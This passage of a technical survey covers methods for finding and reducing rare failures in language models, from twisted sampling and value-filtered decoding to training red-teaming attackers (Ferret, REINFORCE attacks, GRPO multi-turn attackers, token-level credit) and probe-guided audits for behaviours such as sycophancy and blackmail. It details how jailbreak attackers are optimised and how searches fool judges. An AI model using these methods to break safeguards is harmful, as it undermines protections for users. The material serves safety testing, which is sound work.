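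Even a critic that is exactly backwards shows the effect. In the worked example, such a critic might give the good opening a twist of 0.1 and every bad opening a twist of 1. Of 1,000 sampled openings, about ten are good, and resampling leaves about one of them, which leads to a failure 10% of the time. When it does, its final weight is 1 / 0.1 = 10. About 90% of runs therefore estimate a failure rate of zero, and most of the others estimate about 1 in 100. The average over many runs is the correct 1 in 1,000, but a tester who does only one run will almost certainly be misled.

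Blind sampling of 1,000 responses gives one failure on average, and the error is as large as the estimate. With accurate twists, all 1,000 partial responses descend from the ten or so good openings, about 100 of them end in failure, and the error falls to about a third of the estimate. The guarantee holds only if a twist is never exactly zero for a prefix that can still lead to a failure, because weighting cannot restore a response that the sampler never generates.

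Zhao and colleagues also give a way to check a single setup. The average logarithm of the estimate of Z is always below the true log Z. If the tester has one genuine sample from σ, they can do a second run that forces this sample to survive every round, and the average logarithm of the resulting estimate is above log Z. If the two averages are close together, the samples are also close to σ.

### The average ending, the best ending and values in between

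When the judge gives a graded score r, the usual potential is e^(β × r), and the logarithm of its average is called the soft value:

V_β(prefix) = (1/β) × log E[e^(β × r) | prefix]

When β is close to zero, the soft value is close to the average score. As β grows, it approaches the best score any continuation can reach. The previous section compared a risky opening, which leads to 6 or −6 with equal probability, with a safe one that always leads to 4. The soft value of the risky opening is 1.7 at β = 0.1 and 5.3 at β = 1, and it overtakes that of the safe opening at about β = 0.34. A larger β therefore gives more weight to an occasional excellent ending, much as allowing more attempts does. FaRMA corresponds to the limit of very large β, because it values a prefix only by its best ending.

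Controlled Decoding uses the plain average of r in its exponent, whatever β is. Mudgal and colleagues note that their token-by-token objective is more restrictive than the usual whole-response objective. The difference can be large for rare failures, especially when the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's probability, as in their helpfulness and harmlessness experiments. Suppose a judge gives failures a probability of 0.9 and harmless replies 0.001. The average logarithm is −6.9 for a bad opening and only slightly higher, −6.2, for the good one, because nine in ten of its endings are harmless. With β = 1, steering by this average raises the chance of the good opening from 1% to 2%. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm raises it to 48%, which is the opening's correct share of σ. So a tester looking for rare failures should train the critic to predict the probability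 of failure and take any logarithm afterwards.

### Learning from failures that rarely occur

Both kinds of training in Controlled Decoding have trouble when nearly every example is harmless. A critic that predicts zero for every prefix has a squared error of only one in 1,000 when one reply in 1,000 fails. Contrastive twist learning, the training method that Zhao and colleagues propose, avoids this by giving failures a fixed place in every update. For each prefix length, it changes the critic in the direction

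(average of ∇ log ψ over prefixes of σ) − (average of ∇ log ψ over prefixes the current twists favour)

where ∇ log ψ is the change in the network's weights that would raise the twist. The first term raises the twist on the beginnings of real failures. The second lowers it on the beginnings that the critic already rates highly. When the twisted distribution matches σ, the two terms cancel and learning stops.

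The method first needs examples of failures. A tester can sample from the base model until some turn up. If that takes too long, the sampler can generate full responses with its current twists and weight each one based on the real judge's score. Each example then provides training prefixes of every length.

One experiment used a 33-million-parameter base model that writes children's stories and a toxicity classifier to score them. A story counted as a failure if the classifier gave it more than a 99% probability of being toxic, and collecting such stories by random sampling could take hundreds of thousands of draws. Importance sampling from the unmodified model generally found none. Resampling with learned twists eventually gave tight bounds on the failure rate. Drawing tokens in proportion to p × ψ gave equally tight bounds with orders of magnitude fewer samples, and adding resampling neither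 helped nor hurt. The critic was most useful for choosing tokens, because it prevented unpromising partial responses instead of removing them afterwards.

A second set of tests compared ways of training the sampler, using the classifier's probability as φ. GPT-2 Medium generated the reviews, and the target was one-star reviews. The table gives the KL divergence between the sampler q and the true σ in both directions. KL(q‖σ) is large if the sampler produces text that is rare under σ, and KL(σ‖q) is large if it misses text that does occur under σ.

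| Training method | Toxic stories, KL(q‖σ) | Toxic stories, KL(σ‖q) | One-star reviews, KL(q‖σ) | One-star reviews, KL(σ‖q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 | 1.07 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Bellman-style updates | 1.52 | 1.42 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Telling samples of σ from ordinary text (SIXO) | 1.71 | 1.98 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Rollout labels (FUDGE) | 3.24 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning on weighted samples, no critic (DPG) | 1.09 | 1.12 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
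| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 0.98 | 1.32 | 1.04 | 0.87 |

A KL(σ‖q) of 1.07 means that the sampler gives a typical toxic story about a third of the probability it should have. The critic trained on rollout labels gives it about a seventh. For toxic stories, PPO does best on KL(q‖σ) but worse on KL(σ‖q), so it produces convincing failures but misses some kinds, which is a drawback in red teaming because coverage matters.

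The case for an explicit critic is weaker than the case for contrastive training. DPG fine-tunes a language model directly on weighted examples of σ, without learning twists, and nearly ties with the contrastive critic on toxic stories. DPG was clearly better on a third task, filling in missing text, where exact samples of σ were easy to get. Its KL(σ‖q) there was 4.90, compared with 8.87. All of these models are tiny, and the story task uses a single prompt. Still, the experiments show that a model can learn to score prefixes for a failure that rare, which the previous section left open.

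### Finding failures in order to make them rarer

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same group, uses such a sampler in safety training. Ordinary reinforcement learning directly lowers the probability of a bad reply only when the model writes it. As training succeeds, the model writes fewer bad replies, so the correction fades before they are all gone. A failure rate of one in a million still means 1,000 failures over a billion queries.

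Their method, RePULSe, trains the target p and a second language model q together. For each prompt, the loop runs as follows:

1. The second model writes several replies.
2. Each reply gets a weight proportional to p(reply) × e^(−β × r) / q(reply), scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The heaviest weights go to replies that score badly, that the target might well write and that q has undersampled.
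3. A contrastive update moves q towards the heavily weighted replies.
4. The target writes its own replies, and standard reinforcement learning raises the probability of those that score above average and lowers the rest.
5. The same update also lowers the target's probability of writing q's replies, in proportion to their weights and to a setting α. With α = 0, only the standard training remains.

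RePULSe has no separate critic network. It reads the twist from the ratio of the two models' probabilities for the next token. If q has learned σ perfectly, this ratio is

q(token | prefix) / p(token | prefix) = ψ(prefix + token) / ψ(prefix)

The ratio therefore measures how much one token changes the expected potential, and multiplying the ratios along a prefix gives the prefix's value relative to an empty reply's. For "extraordinary" in the poem example, the ratio would be 0.9 / 0.215, or about 4.2. This is a valid way to estimate value, but the value is the expected potential e^(−β × r), not the probability of failure.

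The researchers compared RePULSe with PPO, with REINFORCE (a simpler form of reinforcement learning), with REINFORCE using extra penalties for low scores, and with a version of RePULSe that used the target's own samples in place of q's. Every method got the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the target. In a toy test, DistilGPT2 completed one prompt with two tokens, so the researchers could calculate the exact probability of a list of bad words. That probability fell quickly and then levelled off under the standard methods, but kept falling to a much lower level under RePULSe. Average reward was almost the same.

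The more realistic tests used a 135-million-parameter model writing up to 20 tokens and a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model writing up to 100. Each was trained on 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. A reply counted as bad if its reward fell below a low threshold. For the larger model, RePULSe gave a better trade-off between average reward and the rate of bad replies than the baselines. For the smaller model, it beat the baselines on this trade-off only where bad replies were already rare. RePULSe also seemed to lower the success rate of an automated search for adversarial prompts, but that test covered only ten prompts.

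The same reward model guided the training and determined which replies counted as bad, so the target may have learned only to avoid that model's low scores. RePULSe's advantage also depends on the baselines having little left to gain from further training. When the penalty for drifting from the original model was lower and learning took longer, RePULSe was still far behind baselines that had made twice as many passes over the data. The researchers also expect q to find less to learn from when the target starts out well behaved, as a frontier model would.

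A ratio between two models' token probabilities estimates value only if training has tied it to the outcomes of finished responses. *Dynamic Evil Score-Guided Decoding* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) steers a target model with a token score derived from a small fine-tuned model. This score is a heuristic because the small model is not trained to predict how the target's responses will turn out.

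### A threshold on the probability of a safe ending

Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, define the value of a prefix as the probability that the base model will complete it safely. This is a true value function by definition, and subtracting it from one gives the probability of an unsafe completion. To estimate the value, they train a small network on the base model's internal activations to predict whether a language-model judge will call the finished response safe.

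The method uses the values as a filter in place of the exponential formula. The base model proposes a token, and the filter rejects it if the resulting prefix's value is below a threshold c. Accepted tokens keep their relative probabilities. If every token in a batch of candidates fails, the method takes the one with the highest value.

With exact values, filtering can never make the model less safe on average, and the researchers can bound how often it interferes for no reason. For a prompt whose replies are safe with probability p, the share of safe replies that the filter would have interrupted is at most

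c / (1 − c) × (1 − p) / p

In the worked example, p is 0.999. A threshold c of 0.95 blocks the one dangerous opening, whose value is 0.9, and the bound on the share of harmless replies blocked is 1.9%. The true share is 0.9%, because nine in ten replies with that opening would have been harmless. The bound is much less useful for a less safe model. It reaches 100% when p and c are both 0.8.

The proof does not hold for a learned critic, so Einbinder and colleagues set the threshold using held-out safe responses instead. The rate of needless interventions then stayed close to the level they had chosen. They also added random noise to the critic's estimates, with a standard deviation up to twice that of the estimates, and compared the filter with Controlled Decoding. The table gives the share of harmless replies, with standard errors of about 0.02 to 0.03.

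| Dataset | No steering | Filter, no noise | Filter, highest noise | Controlled Decoding, no noise | Controlled Decoding, highest noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.84 | 0.935 | 0.945 | 0.905 | 0.890 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.76 | 0.935 | 0.875 | 0.795 | 0.795 |
| BeaverTails | 0.86 | 0.925 | 0.895 | 0.885 | 0.870 |

The filter did better in 14 of the 15 combinations of dataset and noise level. The table doesn't really show that an exponential amplifies errors in the critic, though the researchers take it as support for that argument. Controlled Decoding lost almost nothing as the noise rose, and the filter had the largest drop, on PKU-SafeRLHF. Controlled Decoding also ran at β = 0.2, where a token with value 1 gains at most 22% over a token with value 0, so errors in the critic could have little effect. The filter was safer at these settings, but a test of robustness would need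 to compare the two methods at equal strength.

The paper does not apply the bound to red teaming, but the proof also works with failures in place of safe replies. A search that discards every prefix whose probability of failure drops below c loses at most c / (1 − c) × (1 − f) / f of the failures, where f is the failure rate at the start. If one reply in 1,000 fails, a search with an exact critic can discard any prefix whose chance of failure has fallen to one in 10,000 and still keep at least 90% of the failures. A threshold of one in 100 carries no guarantee. With a learned critic, the tester would have to calibrate the threshold on held-out failures, which are hard to find.

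## Does token-level credit make attacker models better than one score per response?

A red-teaming attacker usually learns from one score for each of the target's replies. Token-level credit divides that score among the words of the attacker's message. This seems to help, but the evidence comes from a single system, whose attacker also needed a strategy for the whole conversation. Attackers can also achieve a good deal with just one score per reply.

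### Ranking finished candidates

Rainbow Teaming, a method from 2024, searches for prompts that are varied as well as effective. It keeps its prompts in a grid, with a row for each category of harm and a column for each style of prompt, and each cell holds the best prompt so far. At each step, a language model rewrites one of the prompts to fit another cell, and a judge decides whether the new prompt replaces the one already there.

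*FERRET* (Pala, Toh and colleagues, 2025) generates up to five new prompts at each step instead of one. The target model answers them all, a classifier discards prompts in the wrong category, and a scoring function picks the best of the rest. That prompt replaces the cell's current one if it scores higher. This is best-of-N selection repeated up to 2,000 times, and every score covers a whole prompt and its whole reply.

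The researchers tried four scoring functions. The simplest is the probability of "unsafe" according to Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier. In the second, a general language model (Mistral 7B) compares candidates two at a time. The third uses these comparisons to eliminate weak candidates and the classifier to choose the winner. The fourth is a trained reward model. To get its training data, the researchers had Mistral and Llama Guard rank five new prompts and the existing one by harmfulness. They treated each pair of neighbours in the ranking as a preference, which gave five pairs per ranking and 24,000 in total. The reward model's scores therefore reflect the judgments of those two models.

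The table gives attack success rates on two targets, as measured by Llama Guard 2 and by GPT-4.

| Search | Llama 2 7B, Llama Guard 2 | Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B, Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow Teaming | 49% | 92% | 60% | 90% |
| Rainbow Teaming with category filter | 89% | 81% | 92% | 80% |
| Ferret, classifier score | 100% | 78% | 100% | 76% |
| Ferret, pairwise comparison | 97% | 75% | 99% | 89% |
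| Ferret, comparison and classifier | 94% | 91% | 95% | 80% |
| Ferret, reward model | 95% | 95% | 94% | 89% |

The main result is a rise in success rate from 49% to 95% on Llama 2. Most of this comes from the category filter, which raises Rainbow Teaming to 89% without a new scoring function. Llama Guard 2 counts a success only if the reply is harmful in the category assigned to the cell, and the unfiltered search often produced harmful replies in other categories. GPT-4 counted any unsafe reply, and by that measure Rainbow Teaming already reached 92% without the filter. The archive has 110 cells, so the gap between 92% and 95% is three prompts.

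Ranking several candidates sped up the search. With the reward model, Ferret reached a 75% attack success rate, as measured with Llama Guard 2, in 112 minutes, compared with 202 for the filtered baseline. The gap was smaller at 90%, which took Ferret 299 minutes and the baseline 352. The quality of the scorer also mattered. The search peaked at 84% with a reward model built on a network of half a billion parameters, and at 95% with one built on eight billion.

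The two scores of 100% are less impressive than they look because Llama Guard 2 both chose the winners and graded them. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Rainbow Teaming's developers had the same problem earlier when their search fooled the reward model that first scored its prompts, so they switched to a judge that compares prompts.

Ferret's prompts also transferred to other models slightly better than the baseline's, with average success rates of 42.6% and 38.5%. The published averages, 51% and 47%, are higher because they include the targets that each search had optimised against.

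### Averaging over the target's replies

Ferret scores a single random reply to each prompt. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, make the average over replies the thing to maximise:

E[judge score of the reply | prompt]

This is the value V from the first section, taken before the target has written anything. The researchers wanted it to replace an older objective, common in searches that have access to the target's weights, which is the probability that the target begins with one particular sentence agreeing to the request. The older objective gives feedback on every token of that sentence, but it measures the wrong thing. In one example, the search got Gemma 1.1 7B to start with the chosen words more than 60% of the time, and the model then finished its reply harmlessly. In the worked example of the second section, where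 the good opening leads to a failure 10% of the time, raising the probability of that opening to 60% would still give a failure rate of only 6%.

To maximise the average, the search samples several replies and gives each one a weight:

weight = its own score − the average score of the other replies

Suppose the target gives four replies to a prompt, and the judge scores one of them 0.9 and the others 0.1. Each reply's weight is its score minus the average of the other three scores, so the high-scoring reply gets 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and each of the others gets 0.1 − 0.37 = −0.27. The search then changes the prompt to make replies with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. REINFORCE, the method behind this rule, needs no critic and no score for unfinished text.

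If all four replies are harmless and score zero, all the weights are zero and the search learns nothing. Geisler and colleagues therefore add a small constant to the average that they subtract, which pushes the search away from the replies it already gets. When failures are rare, this gives the search little information about where to find them, so they also include known harmful replies among the samples. Each step uses at most four replies, and only one is an ordinary random draw, so a tester cannot use the average to estimate the target's failure rate.

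To save time, the search cuts each reply at 128 tokens, while the final evaluation allows 512. The judge may therefore be scoring unfinished text during the search.

Replacing token-by-token feedback about a fixed opening with a score for the whole reply made attacks much more successful, because the new score measured what the tester was looking for. With the search procedure otherwise the same, success on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, roughly doubled for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. For a version of Llama 3 with an added defence, it rose from 2% to 50%.

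This method also combines one score per response with token-level credit. The judge gives one number for the reply, but the search can use gradients through the target's network to assign credit to every prompt token, by computing how each token affects the probability of each reply. A tester who can only exchange messages with the target has no such gradients and must divide the credit another way or not at all.

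### Sharing one score among all the tokens

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, leave it undivided. Their attacker is a language model that holds a conversation of several turns with the target, and GPT-4.1 scores each of the target's replies from 0 to 1. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, train the attacker with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which became popular for training reasoning models. The attacker makes several attempts at the same goal, and each message gets an advantage:

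advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

With scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the advantages are about 1.7 for the best message and −0.6 for each of the others. Every token in a message gets the same advantage, so the word that made the attack succeed gets as much credit as the comma after it.

The errors average out over many messages. Suppose the attacker in the poem audit mentions the months of work in half its messages, and the mention raises the chance of flattery from 10% to 30%. After about 100 messages, the difference in flattery rates between the two halves is around 2.5 times its standard error, so training can begin to distinguish the mention from words that have no effect. If the mention instead raises the chance from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the same certainty takes about 17,000 messages.

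Token-level credit could shorten that process considerably if it goes to the right words, but if it goes to the wrong ones, further training reinforces the mistake. A shared score is noisy but lacks this built-in bias, so the case for token-level credit is strongest where success is rare and the credit rule is accurate.

Bullwinkel and colleagues add feedback through a second score, which rates the attacker's own messages for coherence, staying on the goal and following the assigned strategy. Like the first score, it applies to each message as a whole, but it gives the attacker something to learn from even when the target refuses everything. They normalise the two scores separately before adding them, because a score that varies little would otherwise have almost no effect on the total.

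When each turn is scored by its own reply, a message that meets a refusal gets almost no reward from the main score, whatever happens later. In the poem audit, the mention of the months of work would get almost no reward from it if the flattery came a turn later. The second score partly makes up for this because it also depends on how the messages build on one another. A forecast of how the conversation will end, such as the one that Jao and Lampinen read from the target's activations, would credit the message directly.

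The trained attackers were strong, and they worked against models they had not been trained against. Models whose safety training had been removed did not automatically make good attackers, so the attacker training taught more than willingness to attack. Its main weakness was that the attacks became more alike as training went on, and two recent techniques for preventing this did not solve the problem. This is a serious drawback in red teaming, where finding a new kind of failure is worth much more than finding another example of a known one.

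### Graded rewards and all-or-nothing rewards

In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues, 2026), "dense" and "sparse" describe how finely the reward is graded, not whether it is assigned to individual tokens. The attacker is a small network that chooses among five kinds of edit to a prompt. A helper language model carries out the edit, the target replies, and the reward depends on how closely the replies resemble reference answers. The dense reward is the average similarity, a number between 0 and 1. The sparse reward is 1 if the similarity exceeds 0.7 and 0 otherwise.

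The study computes both rewards once per edit from the whole reply, so it compares a graded score with a pass/fail score. If an edit raises the similarity from 0.55 to 0.65, the graded reward rises by 0.10 and the pass/fail reward stays at 0. If the next edit raises the similarity to 0.71, the graded reward rises by another 0.06 and the pass/fail reward changes to 1.

The table gives attack success rates for four small targets, with 95% confidence intervals over five training runs in brackets. A reply counts as a success if its similarity is at least 0.7 and it contains no refusal words.

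| Target | Unmodified prompts | Pass mark (sparse) | Graded score (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.8% | 32.4% (26.5–38.2) | 36.8% (35.2–38.4) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.0% | 31.4% (28.8–34.0) | 35.2% (33.8–36.6) |
| Qwen3 4B | 16.3% | 63.1% (57.2–69.0) | 46.4% (44.6–48.2) |
| Tiny-aya | 38.8% | 59.2% (54.5–64.0) | 49.4% (47.4–51.3) |

The graded score did better on both Llama models, but the margins were small and the intervals overlapped. The pass mark did clearly better on the other two models. When the researchers put safety classifiers before and after the target, the graded score did better in every combination. They conclude that dense rewards are one of the main drivers of success, which is hard to reconcile with the results on unprotected targets.

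Their explanation is that a pass mark gives too little feedback when the target refuses most of the time. This fits the results with safety classifiers, where a pass mark might give the attacker only zeros. It fits the Qwen result less well, because the pass mark still worked far better on Qwen, which initially refused about as much as the Llama models, judging by the success of unmodified prompts.

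On Qwen, the attacker trained on similarity ended up with a lower average similarity than the one trained on the pass mark, 0.57 compared with 0.65. The researchers also suggest that similarity may be a poor stand-in for success on easier targets, but that would not explain the lower similarity itself. Their suggestion that the graded score let the attacker stop improving once replies were fairly close to the reference seems more likely.

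In one further test, offering the attacker ten kinds of edit instead of five made its results worse, probably because it had to learn how useful each one was from the same number of attempts. In another, longer sequences of edits helped against the Llama models, but sequences of five worked best against Qwen. More feedback and more steps evidently don't improve attacks by themselves. These tests don't show whether testers should score individual tokens, though the results with safety classifiers do support giving partial credit when full success is rare.

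### Finding the words that earned the reward

Belaire and colleagues do divide the credit among tokens. Their attacker has two parts, both adapted from the same Llama model with eight billion parameters. The strategy model reads the conversation and the goal, and writes a short guide for the next turn. The message model then turns the guide into a message, token by token. After the target replies, a guard model gives the probability R that a text is unsafe, and the reward for the turn is

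R(reply) − R(message)

The subtraction favours messages that look harmless themselves. The turn-level critic estimates this reward plus the discounted rewards of all later turns, so a turn that only sets up later ones can still earn credit, which it can't under the GRPO attacker's main score.

For the message model, the researchers add a term for how closely the message follows the guide. Call the total G. The credit for a token is the change in G when that token disappears from the message:

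credit = G(message) − G(message with the token masked)

Assigning credit by masking one word at a time works badly when two words have the same effect. Suppose a message has a G of 0.8, which falls to 0.2 only when both words are masked. Masking either one alone leaves G at 0.8, so each gets zero credit.

Belaire and colleagues therefore mask pairs as well. To limit the number of maskings, they use only the tokens that receive the most attention in the guard model, five in their experiments. They mask each of the five alone and in every pair, 15 maskings in all, and credit each token with the average change over the five maskings that include it. In the example, the two words now get 0.6 / 5 = 0.12 each.

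The pairwise rule also has a flaw. Suppose that in another message with a G of 0.8, one word alone accounts for the 0.6. That word correctly gets a credit of 0.6, but the other four get 0.12 each because each is masked together with it once. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint payoff in game theory, would give those four words no credit, but it requires 31 maskings instead of 15.

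The credits also add up to different totals, 0.24 for the first message and 1.08 for the second, although both have the same G. The token-level critic predicts the discounted sum of these credits, and the message model learns to maximise it, so training favours messages whose effect depends on a single word. Credits based on changes in value, as in the first section, always add up to the final score minus the starting value, so they cannot favour one of two equally good messages from the same starting point in this way.

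A more serious limitation is that the target never answers the masked messages. The guard model evaluates each one alongside the target's original reply, so the credit measures how a word affects the guard model's evaluation, which may differ from its effect on the target. If mentioning months of work made the target's reply effusive, that reply stays the same when "months" is masked, and the word may get hardly any credit. Measuring the effect on the target would require new replies to each masked message. At ten replies per masking, a single message would require 150 replies.

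Gradients can divide a verdict among tokens with less computation than masking. When the judge is a neural network, one backward pass through it estimates how much its verdict would respond to a small change in each token, so every token gets a credit at once. Like masking, though, gradients applied to a fixed exchange explain only the judge's verdict on the reply, not what caused the target to write it.

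Despite these problems, pairwise masking did best when Belaire and colleagues compared four ways of assigning credit. The first alternative spread the reward evenly over the message. The second gave the last token the full reward and each earlier token a little less, so with their discount factor of 0.99, the first token of a 50-token message would get 61%. The third masked only single tokens. This comparison is the best evidence for token-level credit because only the credit assignment changed, and the even split closely resembles GRPO's shared score.

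A likely reason token-level credit helps is that two of the three terms in G depend only on the attacker's message. Masking a word shows whether it makes the message look unsafe or brings it closer to the guide, without requiring a new reply. The advantage may therefore come mostly from better wording, and less from knowing which words affect the target's reply.

### What the ablation can and cannot separate

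Belaire and colleagues also switched off parts of the training. The table gives success against Llama 3.1 8B on HarmBench within five attempts, counting each turn as an attempt.

| Version | What learns | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | Strategy model and message model | 75.2% |
| High level frozen | Message model, with guides from an untrained strategy model | 47.0% |
| Low level frozen | Strategy model, with an untrained message model | 40.7% |
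| Low level only | Message model, without a strategy model | 31.2% |
| Untrained | Nothing | 2.1% |

The 44-point drop from 75.2% to 31.2% doesn't isolate the effect of the turn-level critic, because removing the strategy model takes away much more than the critic. The system gives the goal only to the strategy model, so the message model on its own has no goal to work towards. It also loses the guides and a filter. During training, the full system usually writes several candidate messages and keeps the one that the turn-level critic scores highest.

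In the version with the high level frozen, the strategy model never learns, yet success rises from 31.2% to 47.0%. Training the message model with guides from a model that knows the goal thus recovers nearly 16 of the 44 points.

Token-level training looks stronger when we compare how much training each model adds. Training the message model adds 45 points when the strategy model is untrained and 34.5 when it is trained. Training the strategy model adds 39 points when the message model is untrained and 28 when it is trained, about six points less in both cases. So the poor result of the low-level-only version doesn't show that token-level credit is weak.

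The ablation also does not show that token-level credit is strong. Freezing the message model stops it from learning at all, and a message model trained on one score per message might have gained most of the same 34.5 points. The comparison of credit rules is more direct evidence, but all four rules used the token-level critic, so it tests how to divide the reward, not whether the attacker needs a critic for every token.

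Comparisons with other attackers don't show whether token-level credit helps either. The 75.2% comes from a setting in which the target sees only the latest message, and the full system's rate falls to 62.5% when the target sees the whole conversation. In the easier setting, Belaire and colleagues' adaptation of Ferret reached 31.25%, almost the same as the low-level-only version. WildTeaming, which combines known tactics and uses no token-level credit, reached 65%, well above both frozen versions. With 30 turns and the whole conversation visible, the full system reached 95%, Ferret 82.5% and the low-level-only version 35%. These attackers differ in too many other ways to attribute the gaps to whether they score tokens or whole responses. Changing only the guard model that supplied the reward moved the full system's result between 62.2% and 75.2%.

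The strategy model also seems to account for the variety of the attacks. The full system scored 0.92 on a measure of the average distance between attacks, compared with 0.58 for Ferret and 0.55 for the low-level-only version. Token-level credit without guides evidently does not correct the lack of variety that Bullwinkel and colleagues found with GRPO.

A direct test would train the same two-part attacker twice, with the same goals, guides, target and judge. The message model would learn from one score per message in the first run, without a token-level critic, and from token-level credit in the second. Both runs would also need the same budget, because masking each message 15 times takes judge calls that the simpler attacker could use to grade more attempts.

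## Can scores for each conversation turn replace scores for each token?

An auditor steers a conversation by choosing its next message, so it makes one decision per turn, and a score for each exchange should be enough to choose between conversations. In the one large test of this idea, Jao and Lampinen scored exchanges with a simple readout of the target's activations, and their search drew out the behaviours it sought much more strongly than a Petri audit did. However, most of the improvement came from following several conversations at once, and they did not try a token-level score. An attacker in training also has to learn which words to write, and for that the evidence, all from ordinary agent tasks, favours using both kinds of score.

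### Passing judge scores back through a conversation

Training starts from earlier audits in which a judge has scored every exchange (one message from the auditor and the target's reply) from 0 to 1. Jao and Lampinen convert these scores into values by working backwards from the end of each conversation:

V(exchange) = its judge score + 0.9 × V(next exchange)

The value of the last exchange is its own score, because no exchange follows it. If the auditor tried several messages from the same point, the formula uses either the average or the highest of the values that followed. The researchers call a probe trained on the averages an Expected Value Probe and one trained on the highest values a Max Value Probe.

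In the poem audit, suppose the judge gives 0 to the first exchange and 0.1 to the second, in which the user mentions the months of work. The auditor tries two third messages. The model answers a question about publishers with gushing praise, which scores 0.9, and a question about one line with an honest comment, which scores 0.1. The second exchange gets a value of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 in the average version and 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.91 in the maximum version. The first exchange gets 0.50 or 0.82, although it contains no flattery.

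This formula adds up the scores of all the remaining turns, whereas V in the first section was the expected score at the end. The two can rank conversations differently. Over 12 turns, a conversation that scores 0.3 throughout has a value of 2.15 at its first exchange, while one that scores 0 until it reaches 0.9 in the last turn has a value of only 0.28. Jao and Lampinen measure an audit by its highest score, which is three times as high in the second conversation. The conflict is probably milder in practice because their judge rates the target's replies so far. The score should therefore usually stay high once the behaviour has appeared, and the value then mostly reflects how soon that happens.

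The maximum version also rewards luck, because the target answers each message only once. If two messages each have a 10% chance of scoring 0.9 and otherwise score 0.1, each averages 0.18, but the higher of the two scores averages 0.25. The higher figure is more useful for a search that keeps a lucky reply once it has one.

### One number from the target's activations

The probe estimates the value of a new exchange from the target's activations at a single layer, which form a list of numbers for each token. It averages these lists over the whole exchange, including the auditor's message, then multiplies each entry of the average by a learned weight and adds up the results. The researchers fit the weights by least squares to match the values from the earlier audits as closely as possible, and leave the target itself unchanged. Each behaviour needs its own probe.

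Because the probe's readout is linear, scoring the average of the activations gives the same number as scoring each token and averaging the scores. The probe can therefore score each token, but the labels constrain only the average. Rashid and colleagues found the same gap in reward models trained on whole responses. A tester who reads the probe token by token cannot assume that a sudden jump marks the word that mattered.

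Averaging also dilutes detail. In an exchange of 400 tokens, a single decisive token makes up only 1/400 of the average, although later tokens may also reflect its effect. Jao and Lampinen did not try other ways of combining the tokens.

### The search and its Petri baseline

The beam search keeps four conversations and tries two next messages for each, as in the first section's example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes the messages, and the search uses the probe's values to choose which conversations to keep. Over 12 turns the target writes 96 replies. A judge then scores every exchange, and the highest score is the result of the audit.

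Jao and Lampinen compared five kinds of audit: Petri and four beam searches. One beam search chose the survivors at random, two each used one of the two probes, and one used a judge model. The targets were Google's Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They ran each kind of audit ten times on each model for each of 18 behaviours, including sycophancy, blackmail and disregard for animal welfare, for a total of 2,700 audits.

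Petri leaves the choice of branches to its auditor. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that early versions of the auditor used rollback too little. When the target refused, the auditor repeated similar requests or pressed harder, which usually led to another refusal. Anthropic changed the instructions to encourage earlier rollbacks and describes the result as reasonable but imperfect. Rollback is on by default in the version that Meridian Labs now maintains.

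To equalise the budgets, Jao and Lampinen counted each Petri audit only up to the point where it had used as many tokens as the matching beam search. They calculated this cut-off separately for the auditor's tokens and the target's tokens and used the later one, which slightly favours Petri. But the choice of task favours the beam search, because all 18 behaviours come from Bloom, a companion tool that Anthropic describes as testing chosen behaviours in more depth than Petri, which covers a wider range.

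### What the search adds and what the score adds

The table gives the average of the highest judge scores, with 95% confidence intervals of between ±0.07 and ±0.11.

| Audit | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, same token budget | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random survivors | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, Expected Value Probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, Max Value Probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
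| Beam search, Claude Opus 4.8 judge | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The random version differs from the probe versions only in not using probe scores, so it separates the effect of the search from the effect of the scores. Compared behaviour by behaviour, random selection beats Petri by 0.24 on the smallest model and by 0.15 on each of the others. The probes beat random selection by a further 0.06 to 0.10. All of these differences are statistically significant. Between 60% and 80% of the probes' advantage over Petri therefore comes from the search without any probe scores. Jao and Lampinen summarise their result as scores roughly 50% higher than those of standard audits, but the probes themselves raise scores by 9% to 15% over random selection.

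Random selection does well partly because a capable auditor still writes all the proposals. The audit is also scored by its best exchange, so more exchanges give it more chances at a high score, some of which come from noise in the judge. If the judge's errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest of 96 scores for equally flattering replies is about 0.25 above their true level, and the highest of 12 is about 0.16 above it. Even a Petri audit with only 12 scored exchanges would therefore lose only 0.09 from this effect, which is less than the observed gap.

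Adding eight separate conversations of 12 turns each, which would also use 96 replies, would show whether branching helps or whether the number of attempts explains the gain.

A result of 0.80 in the table means that the strongest example in a typical audit scored 0.80, not that the target often misbehaves.

### A judge that forecasts

The Opus 4.8 judge in the last row reads the conversation so far and predicts how strongly the target will show the behaviour in the coming turns, rather than grading the latest reply. Its instructions allow a high score when the target is becoming less resistant, even if the behaviour has not yet appeared. The search uses the median of three such predictions, which adds three judge calls for every candidate.

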